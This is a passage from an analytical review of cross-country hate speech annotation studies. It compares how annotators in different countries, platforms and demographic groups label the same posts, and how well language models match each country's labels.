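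The team hired all its Australian, British and South African annotators on Prolific, so the choice of platform can't explain differences between these countries. Australia and Britain agreed on 84% of posts, but each agreed with South Africa on only 78%, nearly four standard deviations below the random groups. This gap is therefore the best evidence in the dataset that country matters.

The South African annotators differed from the others in age as well as country. Nearly three quarters were in their twenties, compared with 28% of the Britons. Americans and South Africans were the furthest apart in age and came from different platforms, yet they agreed on 80% of posts, slightly more than South Africans did with Australians or Britons. So neither age nor the choice between Prolific and Mechanical Turk seems to have had a large effect on agreement.

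Race is harder to separate from country, because most of the South African annotators were Black and most of the Australian and British ones were white. Adjusting for race could remove some of the national difference that the researchers wanted to measure, since race is part of what distinguishes the three populations. Without adjustment, the "country" effect may be one that also exists between Black and white people in Britain.

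The "I don't know" answers offer further evidence from Prolific alone:

| Share of "I don't know" answers | Australian posts | South African posts |
|---|---|---|
| Australian annotators | 4.8% | 14.0% |
| South African annotators | 8.4% | 4.3% |

Each group was more sure about posts from its own country. Local knowledge could explain this pattern, but a habit that people pick up on a platform, such as avoiding "I don't know", could not, because it would affect both columns alike. These figures measure how sure people were, not whether they considered the posts hateful.

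No such comparison exists for Singapore. Tictag supplied all the Singaporean annotators and no others, so the data can't separate the effect of the country from that of the platform. This matters because Singapore was in four of the five pairs that agreed least, if South Africa's tied results are counted only once, and because the correlation with cultural distance depends on Singapore.

### Disagreement within Singapore

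Singapore also had the lowest internal agreement, with an alpha of 0.344. A country whose own annotators disagree will match other countries less often, even if its people lean the same way. Suppose that 90% of people in country A and 70% of people in country B would call a certain post hateful. Most people in both countries consider it hateful, but small panels often miss this:

| | Two people agree | Two panels of five agree |
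|---|---|---|
| Both from A | 82% | 98% |
| One from A and one from B | 66% | 83% |
| Both from B | 58% | 73% |

*Seeing Hate Differently* (Cai and Zafarani, 2025) compared individual annotators in CREHate and found that Singaporeans agreed less often with each other than with Americans, so it would be misleading to describe Singapore's majority labels as a shared national view from which Americans depart.

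The published alphas allow a rough estimate of how much this lowers agreement between countries. The estimate assumes that the share of people who would call a post hateful varies from post to post, following a beta distribution with an average of 50%. Two separate panels of Singaporeans would then agree on about 79% of posts, as would two panels of South Africans. The figure would be about 82% for Australians and for Britons, and about 84% for Americans.

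By this estimate, disagreement within countries explains about three of the ten percentage points between the agreement of the best pair, Australia and Britain, and that of the worst, Singapore and South Africa. The estimate is crude, because Australia and Britain agreed slightly more than two panels both drawn from either country alone would have under the assumption. But the 74% for Singapore and South Africa is far enough below 79% to suggest that something else also separates them.

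It is also unclear why Singaporeans disagreed with each other. Singapore's large Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, which the category "Asian" combines, may have different norms. Tictag's workers may also have been less careful. Agreement within countries also varies in *Multi3Hate* (2024), a parallel annotation study of a different set of countries, from 0.39 in Mexico to 0.47 in the United States.

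### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish country from platform by hiring people from one country on two platforms and people from two countries on one platform. Suppose that Tictag, or another platform with Singaporean members, could also supply Australians. Three panels would then be enough:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Australians on Prolific and Australians on Tictag | Platform |
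| Australians on Tictag and Singaporeans on Tictag | Country |

Suppose the Singaporeans agreed with the Australian panel on Tictag on 77% of posts. If the two Australian panels agreed with each other on 84%, Singapore's lower agreement would be hard to attribute to the platform. If they also agreed on only 77%, the platform might explain most of Singapore's apparent difference.

Each panel should be paired with a second panel of five from the same country and platform, to measure how often compatriots disagree by chance. Matching the groups by age and education would rule out two more explanations for differences between countries. At CREHate's British rate of pay, five labels for every post would cost about £500 to £650 per panel before fees, depending on whether the attention checks count among the 15 paid posts. Finding a platform with enough people in both countries would be harder than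 paying for the labels; Lee and colleagues used three platforms because of the availability of annotators.

Having more annotators per post makes it easier to attribute polarisation, where a post's ratings cluster around separate peaks, to particular groups of annotators. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) found that in two datasets with about five annotators per post, some polarisation remained however they divided the annotators into groups. They estimate that 20 per post are typically enough to attribute polarisation reliably to groups such as men and women. CREHate has 25, but adding more would not separate the effect of country from that of platform if all the Singaporeans still came from Tictag.

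### Language models tested on the labels

Lee and colleagues also used the labels to test language models, including OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 a definition of hate speech and asked whether each post met it, using five wordings and two orders of the answers. The table compares GPT-4's accuracy on each country's majority labels with the other four countries' average agreement with that country, and with the accuracy of CALM, a 2026 model discussed below.

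| | United States | Britain | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 80.6% | 79.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 74.7% |
| Other four countries' panels | 80% | 80% | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| CALM, 2026 | 85.3% | 85.0% | 83.2% | 83.4% | 81.4% |

GPT-4 matched American labels best and Singaporean labels worst, which the team interprets as cultural bias. But the human panels had similar results and also matched Singaporean labels least, so GPT-4's low accuracy there might just mean that those labels are hard for any outsider to predict.

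To rule out this explanation, the team looked only at posts on which all five annotators from a country agreed. GPT-4's accuracy was still 95.3% for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore. This is stronger evidence of a real difference, because five people clicking at random would all agree on only one post in 16. However, the unanimous posts differed between countries, so Singapore's may have been harder. A systematic difference between Tictag's workers and other Singaporeans could also have contributed to the gap.

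Naming a country in the question changed 6.5% to 8% of GPT-4's answers but did little to adapt them to that country. When the question asked whether a post was hateful in Singapore, accuracy on Singapore's labels fell slightly, from 74.7% to 73.3%. Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Personified*, had more success by stating where a post was made, which brought the answers of Flan-T5, an open model from Google, closer to all five countries' labels. GPT-3.5 remained closer to the labels from the three Western countries than to those from Singapore and South Africa.

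The labels a model learns from also affect its answers. Lee and colleagues trained small classifiers, each on one country's labels, and classifiers trained on different countries' labels agreed on an average of 82.1% of test posts. Some of this disagreement would probably have occurred even between classifiers trained on the same country's labels, but the team did not report how often those agree.

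Later studies have tested newer models on CREHate, but their results are hard to compare with those from 2023. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* used only the 365 posts that all five countries called hateful, so its results can't show which country a model agrees with most. Cai and Zafarani tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on individual annotators' labels, and it predicted 71.1% of them correctly. This doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4, because individual labels are harder to predict than majority labels. When a panel splits three to two, even a correct prediction of the majority label is wrong for two of the five people.

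Cai and Zafarani's own model, which they trained on CREHate, reached 77.4% on the same task. Without information about annotators' backgrounds, including their country, religion and education, it still reached 76.2%.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, report the highest accuracy on majority labels. They built their model on Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, and trained it for the task. The gap between the United States and Singapore was 3.9 points, compared with 6.0 for GPT-4. GPT-4 had no such training, so this does not show that newer models are less biased in general. The GPT-4 results also come from the original paper, not a new test.

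None of these studies repeated the original test with a current general-purpose model. Doing so would be easy, since the labels and the code for querying models are public. But newer models may have been trained on these public labels, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. A fair test would need new posts, labelled by new panels in the same five countries.

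## Parallel annotation across more regions and languages

English is widely used in all five CREHate countries, and the CREHate team needed three platforms to cover them. Other teams have covered more regions by recruiting all their annotators from a single source, and one also translated the posts. They too found that people in different countries label the same posts differently, but their results conflict on which countries' annotators are strict.

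### English comments rated in 21 countries

In *D3CODE*, the largest of these studies, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found English comments. They grouped the countries into eight regions and recruited at least 500 people in each through an online survey panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. In the 2023 preprint of a companion study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, they explain that they did not use an annotation platform because most have too little cultural variety. They had also wanted to include Eastern Europe, but dropped the region because of Russia's war in Ukraine.

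The 4,554 comments came from two datasets that Jigsaw released for toxicity detection. The team chose half of the comments because Jigsaw's annotators tended to disagree about them. Another 40% mention a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the remaining 10% express a moral sentiment. Like CREHate, the collection is therefore much more contentious than ordinary social media.

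Each person rated 35 of these comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people in every region rated each comment. Five harmless control comments, such as advice not to be so hard on yourself, tested whether people were paying attention. The team excluded anyone who rated even one of them as slightly offensive.

Using one panel everywhere avoids CREHate's main weakness, because no country's annotators come from a separate platform. The samples can still differ, since a panel may attract office workers in one country and students in another. The team limited this with quotas for age and gender, but could not always fill them. It wanted at least 15% of annotators in each region to be 50 or older, but got 10% in Sub-Saharan Africa.

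### Which regions took more offence

In the published version of *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, which uses the same ratings, people in the Arab countries gave the highest average score, 1.19, on a scale where 0 means not offensive at all. Latin America followed with 1.13. Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) had the lowest, 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the differences remained after adjusting for age, gender or social status.

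The largest gap, 0.39 points, is small compared with the variation in ratings within each region, where the standard deviation was about 1.2 to 1.5. With thousands of participants, even small differences are statistically significant.

Regional averages also hide differences between neighbouring countries. Chinese participants averaged less than 0.6, which pulled down the score for the whole Sinosphere. The researchers suggest that China's low average could reflect Chinese norms or a peculiarity of the Chinese sample, two thirds of whom were between 30 and 50. The regional differences remained when they left China out.

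Half the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive" language and the other half used their own. The differences between regions were somewhat smaller with the definition, but still clear. This is a weak test of whether guidelines can override national norms, because the definition covered only the top of the scale and left participants to judge milder comments by their own standards.

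### Agreement within and across regions

To see whether people in a region also object to the same comments, Davani and colleagues divided the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else:

group measure = agreement within the group ÷ agreement across groups

Both quantities correct for chance, as Krippendorff's alpha does. A result above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders.

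| Region | Within the region | Across regions | Group measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| India and Singapore | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The team calculated the last column from unrounded figures. The results for Sub-Saharan Africa, North America and Western Europe remained significant after a correction for testing many groups at once.

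Despite the measure of 1.31, the first two columns show that North Americans agreed little with each other, and only slightly more than with outsiders. They disagreed with each other 86% as much as they would have if their ratings had been randomly shuffled, and with outsiders 89% as much. The ratio is large only because both agreement figures are small. If they had been 0.60 and 0.57, the same gap of 0.03 would have given a ratio of 1.05.

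CREHate's alphas were much higher, between 0.34 and 0.46. Some of the difference probably comes from the tasks. D3CODE's five-point scale offers more ways to disagree than CREHate's choice between "hate" and "non-hate", and the D3CODE team deliberately chose comments that had divided people before. With reliability as low as D3CODE's, three people can't establish what people in a region think of a particular comment, but averages over thousands of comments are still informative.

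The Sinosphere could score 1.00 even if each of its countries had its own consistent norms, because pooling countries with different norms lowers the agreement within a region. The region combines Chinese participants, who rarely found anything offensive, with people from three other countries. The same caveat applies to India and Singapore, which the team treated as one region.

### Moral values

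The participants also answered 36 questions about their moral values, which the researchers scored from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. Two of these, care (not hurting others) and purity (avoiding physical or spiritual degradation), help explain the regional differences in the ratings. People who scored a point higher on care than the average for their country rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points.

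These figures don't support Davani and colleagues' conclusion that moral values matter far more than region. Matching the gap between the Arab countries and Oceania would take a difference of nearly three points in care, on a scale that spans only four points. They also estimated the effect of a country's average care score at 0.27, about twice the individual effect, but with only 21 countries the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

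The link between values and ratings could also come partly from how people use scales. Someone who tends to pick high numbers will seem both more moral and more easily offended. When the team sorted participants into six clusters with similar answers, people in one cluster agreed strongly with all six kinds of moral statement and came mostly from India and Singapore, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. But a habit of picking high numbers can't be the whole explanation, because it should have affected all six dimensions, not just care and purity.

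The clusters differed more in cohesion than the regions did, with group measures from 0.75 to 1.46 for clusters and 1.00 to 1.36 for regions. The cluster that agreed least with the moral statements had the lowest measure, which means its members had more in common with outsiders than with each other. Grouping people by shared values can therefore produce a more cohesive group than grouping them by region, but not reliably.

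### Comments about social groups

Regions disagreed most about comments that mention a social group, such as a religion or sexual minority. The team measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the regions' labels for each comment, which averaged 0.47 for these comments, 0.41 for comments chosen because they had divided Jigsaw's annotators, and 0.31 for comments with a moral sentiment.

One comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes. The majority label was "offensive" in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, and "not offensive" in the other four regions, including Western Europe. This split could have arisen by chance rather than from cultural differences. If exactly half the people in every region found the comment offensive, each small panel's majority would be equally likely to go either way, and eight panels would split four to four 27% of the time.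 The researchers also picked this example from thousands because the regions disagreed about it, so it is weak evidence of what people in any of them think.

### Who did not understand

Participants could also answer that they did not understand a comment. One might expect people who speak English as a second language to do so most often, but the opposite happened:

| Region | Share of "I do not understand" answers |
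|---|---|
| North America, Oceania, Western Europe | 6% |
| India and Singapore | 4% |
| Arab countries, Latin America | 3% |
| Sinosphere, Sub-Saharan Africa | 2% |

Differences in age and gender explain little of this. Women chose the answer more often than men (5% against 3%), and people over 50 chose it more often than younger people (5% against 4%). Oceania's sample had more women and more people over 50 than Sub-Saharan Africa's, but that would produce a gap of only about half a percentage point, and the actual gap was four points.

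Perhaps native speakers are better at noticing that they have missed something. A fluent reader may recognise that a comment alludes to an event or an earlier remark, while a less fluent reader may work out the literal meaning without noticing the allusion. Participants also had to claim a high level of English, and someone in Vietnam may have worried that admitting confusion would contradict this claim, a worry a New Zealander would not have had. Survey habits could also matter, as they may have for CREHate's American annotators.

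If people outside the West often guessed, their ratings should agree poorly. That fits the Sinosphere, which had the lowest agreement, but not Sub-Saharan Africa, which tied for the highest. The African participants lived in Ghana and Nigeria, where English is the official language, so many may have understood the comments. Asking everyone to paraphrase a few comments after rating them would show who was guessing.

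Davani and colleagues removed these answers before the rest of their analysis, so their other results exclude ratings where participants admitted confusion but include those where participants guessed.

### The same memes in five languages

If researchers translate content, people who don't read English can judge it too. *Multi3Hate* presents 300 memes, each an image with a short caption, in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the captions in two rounds, and the team avoided captions that relied on wordplay. At least five native speakers from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India or China then labelled each version as hate speech or not.

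The majority labels of two countries matched on average on 74% of the 300 memes, compared with 79% for random groups that mixed annotators from all five countries. The United States and Germany agreed most, at 78%, and the United States and India least, at 67%. As in CREHate, most of the disagreement between two countries would also occur between mixed groups, but the American and Indian panels differed far more than chance would explain.

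Memes about transgender people caused the most disagreement. Agreement on them averaged 61%, and the United States and China agreed on only 42%, or eight of the 19 memes. This is a small sample, but the pattern fits D3CODE's finding that regions disagree most about comments on social groups.

The team asked seven people with ties to both countries why Americans and Indians disagreed. They attributed about 85% of the differences to cultural causes such as social norms, attitudes to minorities, and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. One explained that a meme mocking a brown immigrant is offensive in the United States, but brown people aren't a marginalised group in India. Only 5% of the explanations mentioned language errors, which suggests the translations worked well. The share of cultural causes is less reliable, because people asked why two cultures disagree will naturally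 look for cultural reasons, even where the original annotators simply had different tastes.

The team recruited all 445 annotators on Prolific. At first it required them to live in their home country, but it dropped this requirement for Indians and Chinese after running out of eligible people. Many annotators from these two countries were therefore probably emigrants.

| | United States | Germany | Mexico | India | China |
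|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 105 | 103 | 101 | 66 | 70 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 54% | 61% | 71% | 94% | 93% |
| Aged 20 to 29 | 29% | 64% | 74% | 61% | 60% |
| Memes labelled as hate | 51% | 59% | 55% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's accuracy, English memes | 75.8% | 72.2% | 69.2% | 63.1% | 68.7% |

The last row comes from a test of five models released by 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team tested each model on memes in all five languages, with and without the caption typed into the question. In 42 of these 50 combinations, the model matched American labels best. Asking the question in a country's own language made no consistent difference, and naming the country usually lowered accuracy slightly.

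The Indian labels, like Singapore's in CREHate, may be harder to predict, but some bias towards American judgements also seems likely, at least in these older models. GPT-4o matched only 63% of the Indian labels, compared with 67% for the American panel, yet it came within about two points of the German panel on American labels.

The researchers also trained a small model separately on each country's labels. Its accuracy on Indian labels rose from 62.3% to 69.4% when it was trained on Indian labels, and to 68.8% when it was trained on Chinese labels. Most of the improvement evidently came from learning the task rather than Indian norms.

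### Labelling in a second language

Chinese annotators were the strictest of the five groups in *Multi3Hate* but the most lenient of 21 in D3CODE. One possible reason is that the text was in Mandarin in the first study and English in the second. Psychologists have found that people sometimes make different moral choices in a foreign language, and the linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele reported in 2004 that swear words feel weaker in a second language.

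In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) tested whether language affects hate speech labels by having the same people label comments in English and German. They recruited 30 native German speakers on Prolific who were fluent in English, and showed them 96 comments from the Fox News website, half in English and half in German translation. At least two weeks later, the participants labelled all the comments again, half in the same language as before and half in the other.

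If language changed people's judgements, they should have contradicted themselves more often when it switched. Among the 22 participants who finished and passed every attention check, the reverse happened:

| Second reading | Same label as the first time |
|---|---|
| Same language | 72.3% |
| Other language | 76.9% |

There is no obvious reason why switching language would make people more consistent, so the difference is probably chance. Each percentage is based on about 1,050 pairs of labels, but those come from only 22 people, whose individual rates of giving the same label ranged from 20% to 92%.

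The study therefore found no sign that language alone shifts labels, though it could have missed a small effect. Participants changed their minds about more than a quarter of the comments even when the comments stayed the same, which would hide a slight drop in how offensive they seemed in English. The participants were also fluent in English, which is closely related to their own language. Someone in Japan who reads English with effort might respond quite differently.

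D3CODE gives another reason to doubt that language explains its results. If comments felt milder in a second language, native English speakers should have been the most easily offended. Instead, people in Oceania were among the most lenient, while Egyptians, Brazilians and Argentines were among the strictest.

The contradictory results for China could have other causes. The Chinese participants in D3CODE lived in China, while many of those in the meme study probably lived abroad and were used to other norms. The two studies also used different material and different scales. It would be unwise to call Chinese annotators strict or lenient until both groups have rated the same posts.

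Two different participants gave a comment the same label 64% of the time, only about ten percentage points less often than one participant labelling the same comment twice in the retest. Some of the apparent differences between individuals, or between countries, therefore come from people labelling inconsistently.

### Which groups existing labels match

Researchers can also collect new labels from many countries and compare them with a dataset's existing labels. Santy, Liang and colleagues did this in *NLPositionality* (2023) for 300 posts from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset with mostly British annotators. They recruited 484 people through LabintheWild, a website where unpaid volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves. In return for their labels, participants saw how their answers compared with those of AI systems and of people like them.

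For each group of volunteers, the team averaged the ratings of each post and correlated the averages with Dynahate's labels. The table groups volunteers by where they had lived longest. It shows the group from English-speaking countries, the groups with the highest and lowest correlations among the other eight, and two in between.

| Group | Ratings | Ratings per post | Correlation with Dynahate |
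|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 4,025 | 13.4 | 0.70 |
| Confucian countries | 154 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Protestant Europe | 387 | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| Latin America | 65 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Catholic Europe | 183 | 0.6 | 0.32 |

The team concludes that the dataset aligns best with people from English-speaking countries. But this comparison favours large groups. An average of 13 ratings is much less erratic than a single one, so it will correlate more strongly with almost anything. Averaging k ratings multiplies the correlation by roughly

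√(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r))

where r is the agreement between two members of the group. For the English-speaking group, k is 13.4 and r about 0.40, so the factor is 1.5. A single rating from this group would then have a correlation of about 0.70 ÷ 1.5, or 0.47, with Dynahate's labels. That is no higher than the figure for Confucian countries and only 0.15 above the lowest group. The correction is crude, because it assumes that ratings were spread evenly over the posts, but it suggests that much of the apparent advantage comes from numbers.

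The gap between native and non-native English speakers is more robust to the same correction, which lowers the reported correlations from 0.70 and 0.46 to 0.47 and 0.32. Non-native speakers mostly come from other countries, so the gap could reflect either language or culture.

Perspective API's scores showed a weaker pattern. They had a correlation of 0.34 with ratings from residents of English-speaking countries and 0.36 with those from Confucian countries, even though the English-speaking group was larger. In the companion study to D3CODE, Perspective matched the majority labels of Latin America and the Arab countries best, and those of Oceania and the Sinosphere worst. The researchers suggest this may be because many of the workers who label data for such tools live in poorer countries, or because Perspective often gives high scores, as people in the Arab countries and Latin America did.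 Neither study supports a simple claim that toxicity tools reflect Western judgements.

The volunteers' dataset has since grown, and *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports 1,082 annotators for the toxicity task. Researchers could use the larger dataset to repeat the comparison with the same number of ratings per post from every group, which would make the correction unnecessary.

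### What each design can separate

Each of these studies keeps the content the same, but they differ in what else changes when the country does.

| Study | Language of the posts | Source of annotators | What could be mistaken for an effect of country |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREHate | English | Three platforms | The platform |
| D3CODE | English | One survey panel | Command of English, use of the scale |
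| *Multi3Hate* | Each country's main language | Prolific | Translation, education, emigration |
| Santy and colleagues | English | Volunteers on one website | Number of ratings, reasons for volunteering |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | English and German | Prolific | Not applicable, as all were native German speakers |

These studies have different weaknesses, so a result that recurs in several of them is more credible than one found in a single study. Indians were more likely than Americans to label memes as hateful, and people in India also gave some of the highest ratings in D3CODE, although the first group read memes in Hindi and the second read comments in English. Germany and the United States seem fairly close. They agreed most about the memes, and their regions' average ratings in D3CODE did not differ significantly.

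None of the panels represents the general population. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that requiring good English may have excluded some social groups more than others. In Ghana or Brazil, people who read English well tend to have more schooling than others there, while in New Zealand the requirement excludes hardly anyone. The meme study let people read in their own language, but nearly all its Indian and Chinese annotators had degrees. Among the volunteers, residents of English-speaking countries gave about 80% of the hate speech ratings, and people under 30 gave a similar share.

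This selection could hide differences between countries, because graduates who use international websites may share norms that their neighbours don't. It could also create differences, because a panel of Indian graduates differs from a panel of ordinary Americans in education as well as nationality. Comparing only graduates would remove the second problem, but the samples are too small to do it well. Each meme has about five labels and 54% of the American annotators have degrees, so a typical meme would have fewer than three labels from American graduates.

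## How much of the disagreement is due to country and how much to the individual

Average labels differ between countries, but people within a country also disagree a lot. Some researchers therefore doubt that annotators' demographics explain much of how they label toxic language. If country explains little, it might not matter much where a platform's workers live.

Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018), in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, collected 18,125 toxicity ratings of the same social media comments from crowdworkers in 50 countries. The differences between countries were highly significant, but scores varied more between individuals than between countries. The 21-country study by Davani and colleagues found the same pattern. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance in its offensiveness ratings, country for 2.9% and region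 for 0.7%, so individual differences explained about 11 times as much variance as country and region combined.

These shares describe single ratings. The labels in a dataset usually combine several ratings, which changes the balance between country and individual.

### The parts of a rating

A simple statistical model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + post + country + individual + residual

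Suppose a woman in Leeds gives the cricket post from the first section a 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The overall mean is 1.0. People everywhere find this post more toxic than the average post, which adds 0.9, and Britons rate all posts slightly higher than other people do, which adds 0.2. She is more lenient than most Britons, which subtracts 0.5. The remaining 0.4 is the residual.

A variance component measures how much one of these parts varies, as the average squared distance from its mean. Here is an invented dataset whose components add up to 1, so that each is also a share of the total:

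| Part | What it captures | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Everyone rates a death threat higher than a remark about the weather | 0.40 |
| Country | People in one country rate all posts a little higher | 0.05 |
| Individual | One person rates all posts higher than their compatriots do | 0.20 |
| Residual | Everything else, such as a personal reaction to one post or a careless click | 0.35 |

Researchers estimate how much of the disagreement is due to individuals by giving each annotator a random intercept, a personal baseline that the model adds to all of that annotator's ratings. They assume these baselines follow a bell curve and estimate its width. Posts and countries can have random intercepts too.

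The individual part includes systematic differences between workers as well as noise. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 Mechanical Turk workers label tweets for misogynistic hate speech. The workers' politics, personality, moral integrity and sexist attitudes all affected how many tweets they labelled as hate. Differences in age or race within a country also belong to the individual part of this model, unless researchers add separate terms for them.

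### From a group's average to one person

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In the invented dataset, a typical strict country rates posts 0.22 points (one standard deviation) above average, and a typical lenient country rates them 0.22 points below. If one person from each rates the same post, the person from the strict country will give the higher rating only about 67% of the time.

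In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether demographic groups help predict individual toxicity labels. They used 111,780 labels from 5,002 annotators in a dataset that Deepak Kumar and colleagues published in 2021. Their baseline model had a separate output layer for each annotator, which learned that person's labelling habits. A second version added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third kept these shared layers but assigned annotators to groups at random.

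The real groups did no better than the random ones. For women's labels, the F1 score was 62.2 with the baseline, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men's labels, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. None of the differences was significant for any of the four characteristics.

The baseline model was trained on about 17 labels from each person, so it could learn that someone was strict without being given their age or gender. The experiment shows that group membership added nothing to what the model learned from these labels, but it doesn't show that the groups gave the same labels on average. Orlikowski and colleagues note that group averages can still be a useful starting point for predicting what a person will do.

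### The POPQUORN ratings and their reanalysis

A dispute over the POPQUORN dataset shows how easily researchers can mistake individual differences for group differences. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 262 people from a representative US sample on Prolific to rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, with each person rating about 50. Black participants gave significantly higher ratings than every other racial group, and people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that annotators' backgrounds play a significant role in their judgements.

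Their model had a random intercept for each comment but not for each annotator, so it treated the 13,036 ratings as if almost as many different people had supplied them. But collecting many ratings from one person does not tell you much about other people in that person's country.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, May 2026) repeated the analysis with and without a baseline for each annotator. The table compares each of three groups with Asian annotators. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

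| Group | Difference without baselines | p | Difference with baselines | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.18 | under 0.001 | +0.19 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic | −0.41 | under 0.001 | −0.40 | 0.16 |
| White | −0.11 | 0.005 | −0.10 | 0.46 |

None of the demographic differences remained significant, although their size hardly changed. What changed was the standard error, a measure of how uncertain an estimate is, which grew about 3.6 times. A standard formula explains why. When each person gives m ratings, the variance of a group's average is larger than it would be with independent ratings by a factor of

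1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the share of the variance, after accounting for the post, that comes from individual baselines. Here m is about 50, and the factor is 3.6 squared, or about 13. That implies that ρ is about 0.24. For comparing groups, the 13,036 ratings were therefore worth only about 1,000 independent ones.

Maurer and colleagues also fitted a larger model with 455 possible effects, using a method that pulls weak estimates towards zero. Again, no effect of an annotator characteristic alone remained, but the effects of five comment features did, including the number of hateful words. Two interactions between annotator and comment characteristics also remained. Hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones, and men and women responded differently to comments that named people, such as Trump.

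The reanalysis removes the evidence for general racial and age differences in these data, but it does not show that there are none. A difference of 0.19 points between Black and Asian annotators could be real. A difference of that size would have needed nearly three times as many annotators to reach significance, and more comments per person would have helped very little.

Pei and Jurgens also found that white participants' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the comments' original scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. They inferred that the original annotators were probably white. But a representative American sample has many more white people than Black or Asian people, so this comparison favours the larger group, as Santy and colleagues' comparison of volunteers did.

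### Predicting labels from several characteristics

Single characteristics may be too crude to predict a person's labels, so later studies combined them. Researchers from both sides of this debate, including Pei and Jurgens, collaborated on the first, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025). They trained the language model Llama 3 to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including POPQUORN, from the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with the annotator's ID number.

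Demographics improved the model's predictions somewhat when it was trained on other ratings by the same annotators, but ID numbers improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics made almost no difference. Most of the improvement from demographics was for people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a degree, that description works as an ID number, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

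Zhang and Çöltekin reached the opposite conclusion in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (April 2026). They used the Measuring Hate Speech and Kumar datasets, and gave their model eight or nine characteristics of each annotator, such as education, political ideology and age. The model represents each annotator as a point in space. During training, it moves two annotators' points closer together when they give the same text the same label and further apart when they disagree.

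They reasonably argue that the 2023 experiment failed because about 20 labels per person are too few to train a separate output layer for each annotator. But their own improvement depends heavily on the encoder, which turns text into numbers. The table gives F1 scores for predicting individual labels.

| Encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with demographics | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with demographics |
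|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

Demographics seem to help enormously with Sentence-BERT, the encoder used for the main results, but much less with the other two. With those, the improvement on hate speech is about 0.01, less than the scores varied between training runs. The improvement on toxicity is more convincing, at just over 0.03, but it may not be due to demographics alone, because the text-only model was trained on majority labels and the demographic model on individual ones.

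Zhang and Çöltekin also divided the data by text, not by annotator. In the hate speech data, nearly every annotator in the test set had also supplied training labels, so the model could again have used unusual combinations of characteristics to identify individuals. Testing it on new annotators would show whether it did.

They found that annotators' nearest neighbours in the hate speech model had the same level of education 63% of the time, compared with 24% by chance, and took this as a sign that education is strongly associated with people's judgements. But the model calculates each annotator's position from characteristics that include education, so people with the same education would tend to be neighbours even if education had no effect on their labels.

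### Why averaging does not remove a country effect

The evidence so far suggests that demographics poorly predict how one person will label one post. But researchers who build datasets usually want to know how a group's combined label would change if the group came from another country.

Suppose n people from the same country rate a post, and a researcher takes the average. Some of them are strict and others lenient, so their individual deviations partly cancel out. The variance of an average of n independent deviations is the variance of one deviation divided by n. The same applies to the residuals. But the country part is the same number in all n ratings, so the average contains all of it. The variance of the panel's average around the post's worldwide average is therefore

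country + (individual + residual) ÷ n

With the invented figures, this is 0.05 + 0.55 ÷ n. The last column of the table shows the chance that the strict country's panel in the earlier example gives the post a higher average rating than the lenient country's panel.

| Annotators per country | Individual and residual | Country | Country's share | Strict panel rates higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 8% | 67% |
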